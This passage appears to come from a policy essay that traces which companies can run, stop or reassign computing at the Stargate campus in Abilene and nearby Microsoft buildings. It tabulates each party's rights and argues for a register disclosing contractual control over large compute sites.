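Lancium, the landowner, leases 900 acres to the developers, according to Bisnow. Epoch AI reports that the electricity comes from both the grid and on-site natural gas generators, so a cut by the utility might not stop the whole campus. The law firm Husch Blackwell advised Crusoe on how to structure the sale of private energy to the tenants, so the contracts for that energy could give its seller a separate way to stop the computing.

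Crusoe, Blue Owl's funds and Primary Digital Infrastructure, the buildings' sponsors, started with a $3.4 billion joint venture for two buildings. Crusoe (2025) announced six more in May 2025, which brought the venture to $15 billion and 1.2 gigawatts. The partners have not published how they divided the equity or which company holds title to the buildings.

JPMorgan arranged a $2.3 billion construction loan for the first two buildings, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing for Development* (2025). The research firm Sacra reports a $7.1 billion loan for the other six. The two loans total $9.4 billion, close to the $9.6 billion Sacra gives for JPMorgan's debt across the whole project. Adding $5 billion of equity to Sacra's figure gives $14.6 billion, close to the announced $15 billion, so the total is fairly reliable. But JPMorgan may have sold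 much of the debt to other lenders.

Oracle's role took longer to confirm. The joint venture's partners said only that a "Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant" had leased the first two buildings, and Data Center Dynamics relied on earlier press reports to identify the tenant as Oracle. Sacra adds that the campus runs on Oracle's cloud platform, which suggests that Oracle administers the servers as well as owning the chips. Epoch AI's November 2026 directory entry lists OpenAI as the user.

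Even documents from companies involved in a deal need checking. Kirkland & Ellis, which advised Blue Owl, described Stargate as a "federal government initiative", although private companies lead it. Crusoe wrote that each building could run up to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s", but an NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips. Taken literally, the eight buildings would hold 28.8 million chips, far more than the world's stock of AI compute at the end of 2025. Crusoe almost certainly meant 50,000 chips per building, or 400,000 across all eight. That total fits Epoch's estimate of 1,019,000 H100 equivalents, since each of these chips is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

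The newest tenant, Microsoft, will be next door. OpenAI and Oracle had planned to expand the campus but dropped the idea after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). Meta then considered leasing the site, with Nvidia's help. Three weeks later, Crusoe announced that it would build there for Microsoft instead, with an on-site power plant, according to Fortune.

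The table applies the procedure to both projects. The dates are those of the latest evidence for each party's role.

| Party | Decide what runs | Stop it | Give the capacity to someone else | Trigger and notice period | Confidence in its role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lancium, landowner | No | Possibly, through the power connection | The site only, once the ground lease ends | Unknown | High (2025) |
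| Seller of on-site power, name uncertain | No | Possibly part of the campus | No | Unknown | Low (2026) |
| Crusoe, developer and part-owner | No | Yes, through power and cooling | Space and power only, once Oracle's lease ends | 15-year lease reported; default terms unknown | High (May 2025) |
| Blue Owl funds and Primary Digital, partners | No | Unknown | Unknown; they may have vetoes over a sale or new lease | Unknown | High, but equity split unknown (May 2025) |
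| JPMorgan and any other lenders | No | Probably only after a default | The buildings only, after a default | Unknown | Medium; current lenders unknown (2025) |
| Oracle, chip owner and building tenant | Technically yes, but it has sold this right to OpenAI | Yes | Technically yes; its contract with OpenAI limits this | Unknown | High (November 2026) |
| OpenAI, user | Yes | Yes, its own jobs | Unknown | Unknown | High (November 2026) |
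| Microsoft, chip owner next door | Yes, once the buildings open | Yes, once they open | Probably, once they open | Unknown, including whether it leases the buildings | High as chip owner, medium as user (July 2026) |

The names are mostly reliable, but nearly every trigger and notice period is unknown. The county's land records might contain the mortgage and a memorandum of the ground lease. If OpenAI files to go public, its prospectus could also disclose when it or Oracle can end their contract, as Anthropic's prospectus did for its contracts with suppliers.

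The table will also need updating soon. Epoch expects Microsoft's two buildings to hold 1,481,000 H100e by the end of 2027. That is 45% more than the whole Stargate campus has now, with 18% less power for computing. If the Stargate campus stays the same size, Microsoft's chips would make up 59% of the compute at the two sites. Epoch lists Microsoft only as the "likely" user. Microsoft also rents compute to OpenAI, so OpenAI could still run models in buildings it decided not to lease.

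### Objections to tracing and disclosure

Companies argue that their contracts contain trade secrets, which is often true of prices. But a company can disclose who may end a contract, for what reason and after how long without disclosing the price. TeraWulf disclosed that Google has 30 days to respond to a default by Fluidstack, but withheld the schedule of termination fees. A rule requiring companies to disclose only parties, rights, triggers and notice periods would fill most of the gaps in the Abilene table.

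Security has become a more serious concern since the drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. A list of operators and lenders would not tell an attacker much about where to aim, since satellite images already show the buildings and some permit applications include blueprints. Details of administrator accounts, network links and backup power would be much more useful, but nobody needs to publish them to show which company has control.

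Regulators could receive the sensitive parts in confidence. But outsiders could not check those records, and they could lose the indirect benefit of regulators having them if the government changed its policy. FinCEN's register was confidential, and the government is now deleting much of it.

The cost of reporting was a strong argument against FinCEN's register, which covered tens of millions of companies, many of them small. A compute register could be far smaller. The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, so a register limited to sites with at least 10,000 H100e would have covered at most about 2,000 sites. Each report would take more work than a list of shareholders, though, because lawyers would have to read the leases, loans and cloud contracts and update the report when any of them changed. Developers could also split a campus among several companies to stay under the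 threshold, so the rule would have to count linked sites together, as the November export rule does.

Some companies have legal rights they can't exercise. Nexperia still has the votes in its Chinese subsidiaries but can't make their managers obey. A lender may have the right to take over a cluster but no staff who could run it. By contrast, Oracle has the technical ability to shut OpenAI out at Abilene, whether or not its contract allows this. A register would need to list both legal rights and technical access to cover both kinds of control.

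A right can matter even if its holder never uses it. For example, SpaceX can end its agreements with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, which could help it negotiate a higher price while the chips keep running. The tracing record should therefore include unused rights, but with lower confidence than powers that holders have already used, such as Microsoft's ability to disable a customer's cloud subscriptions.
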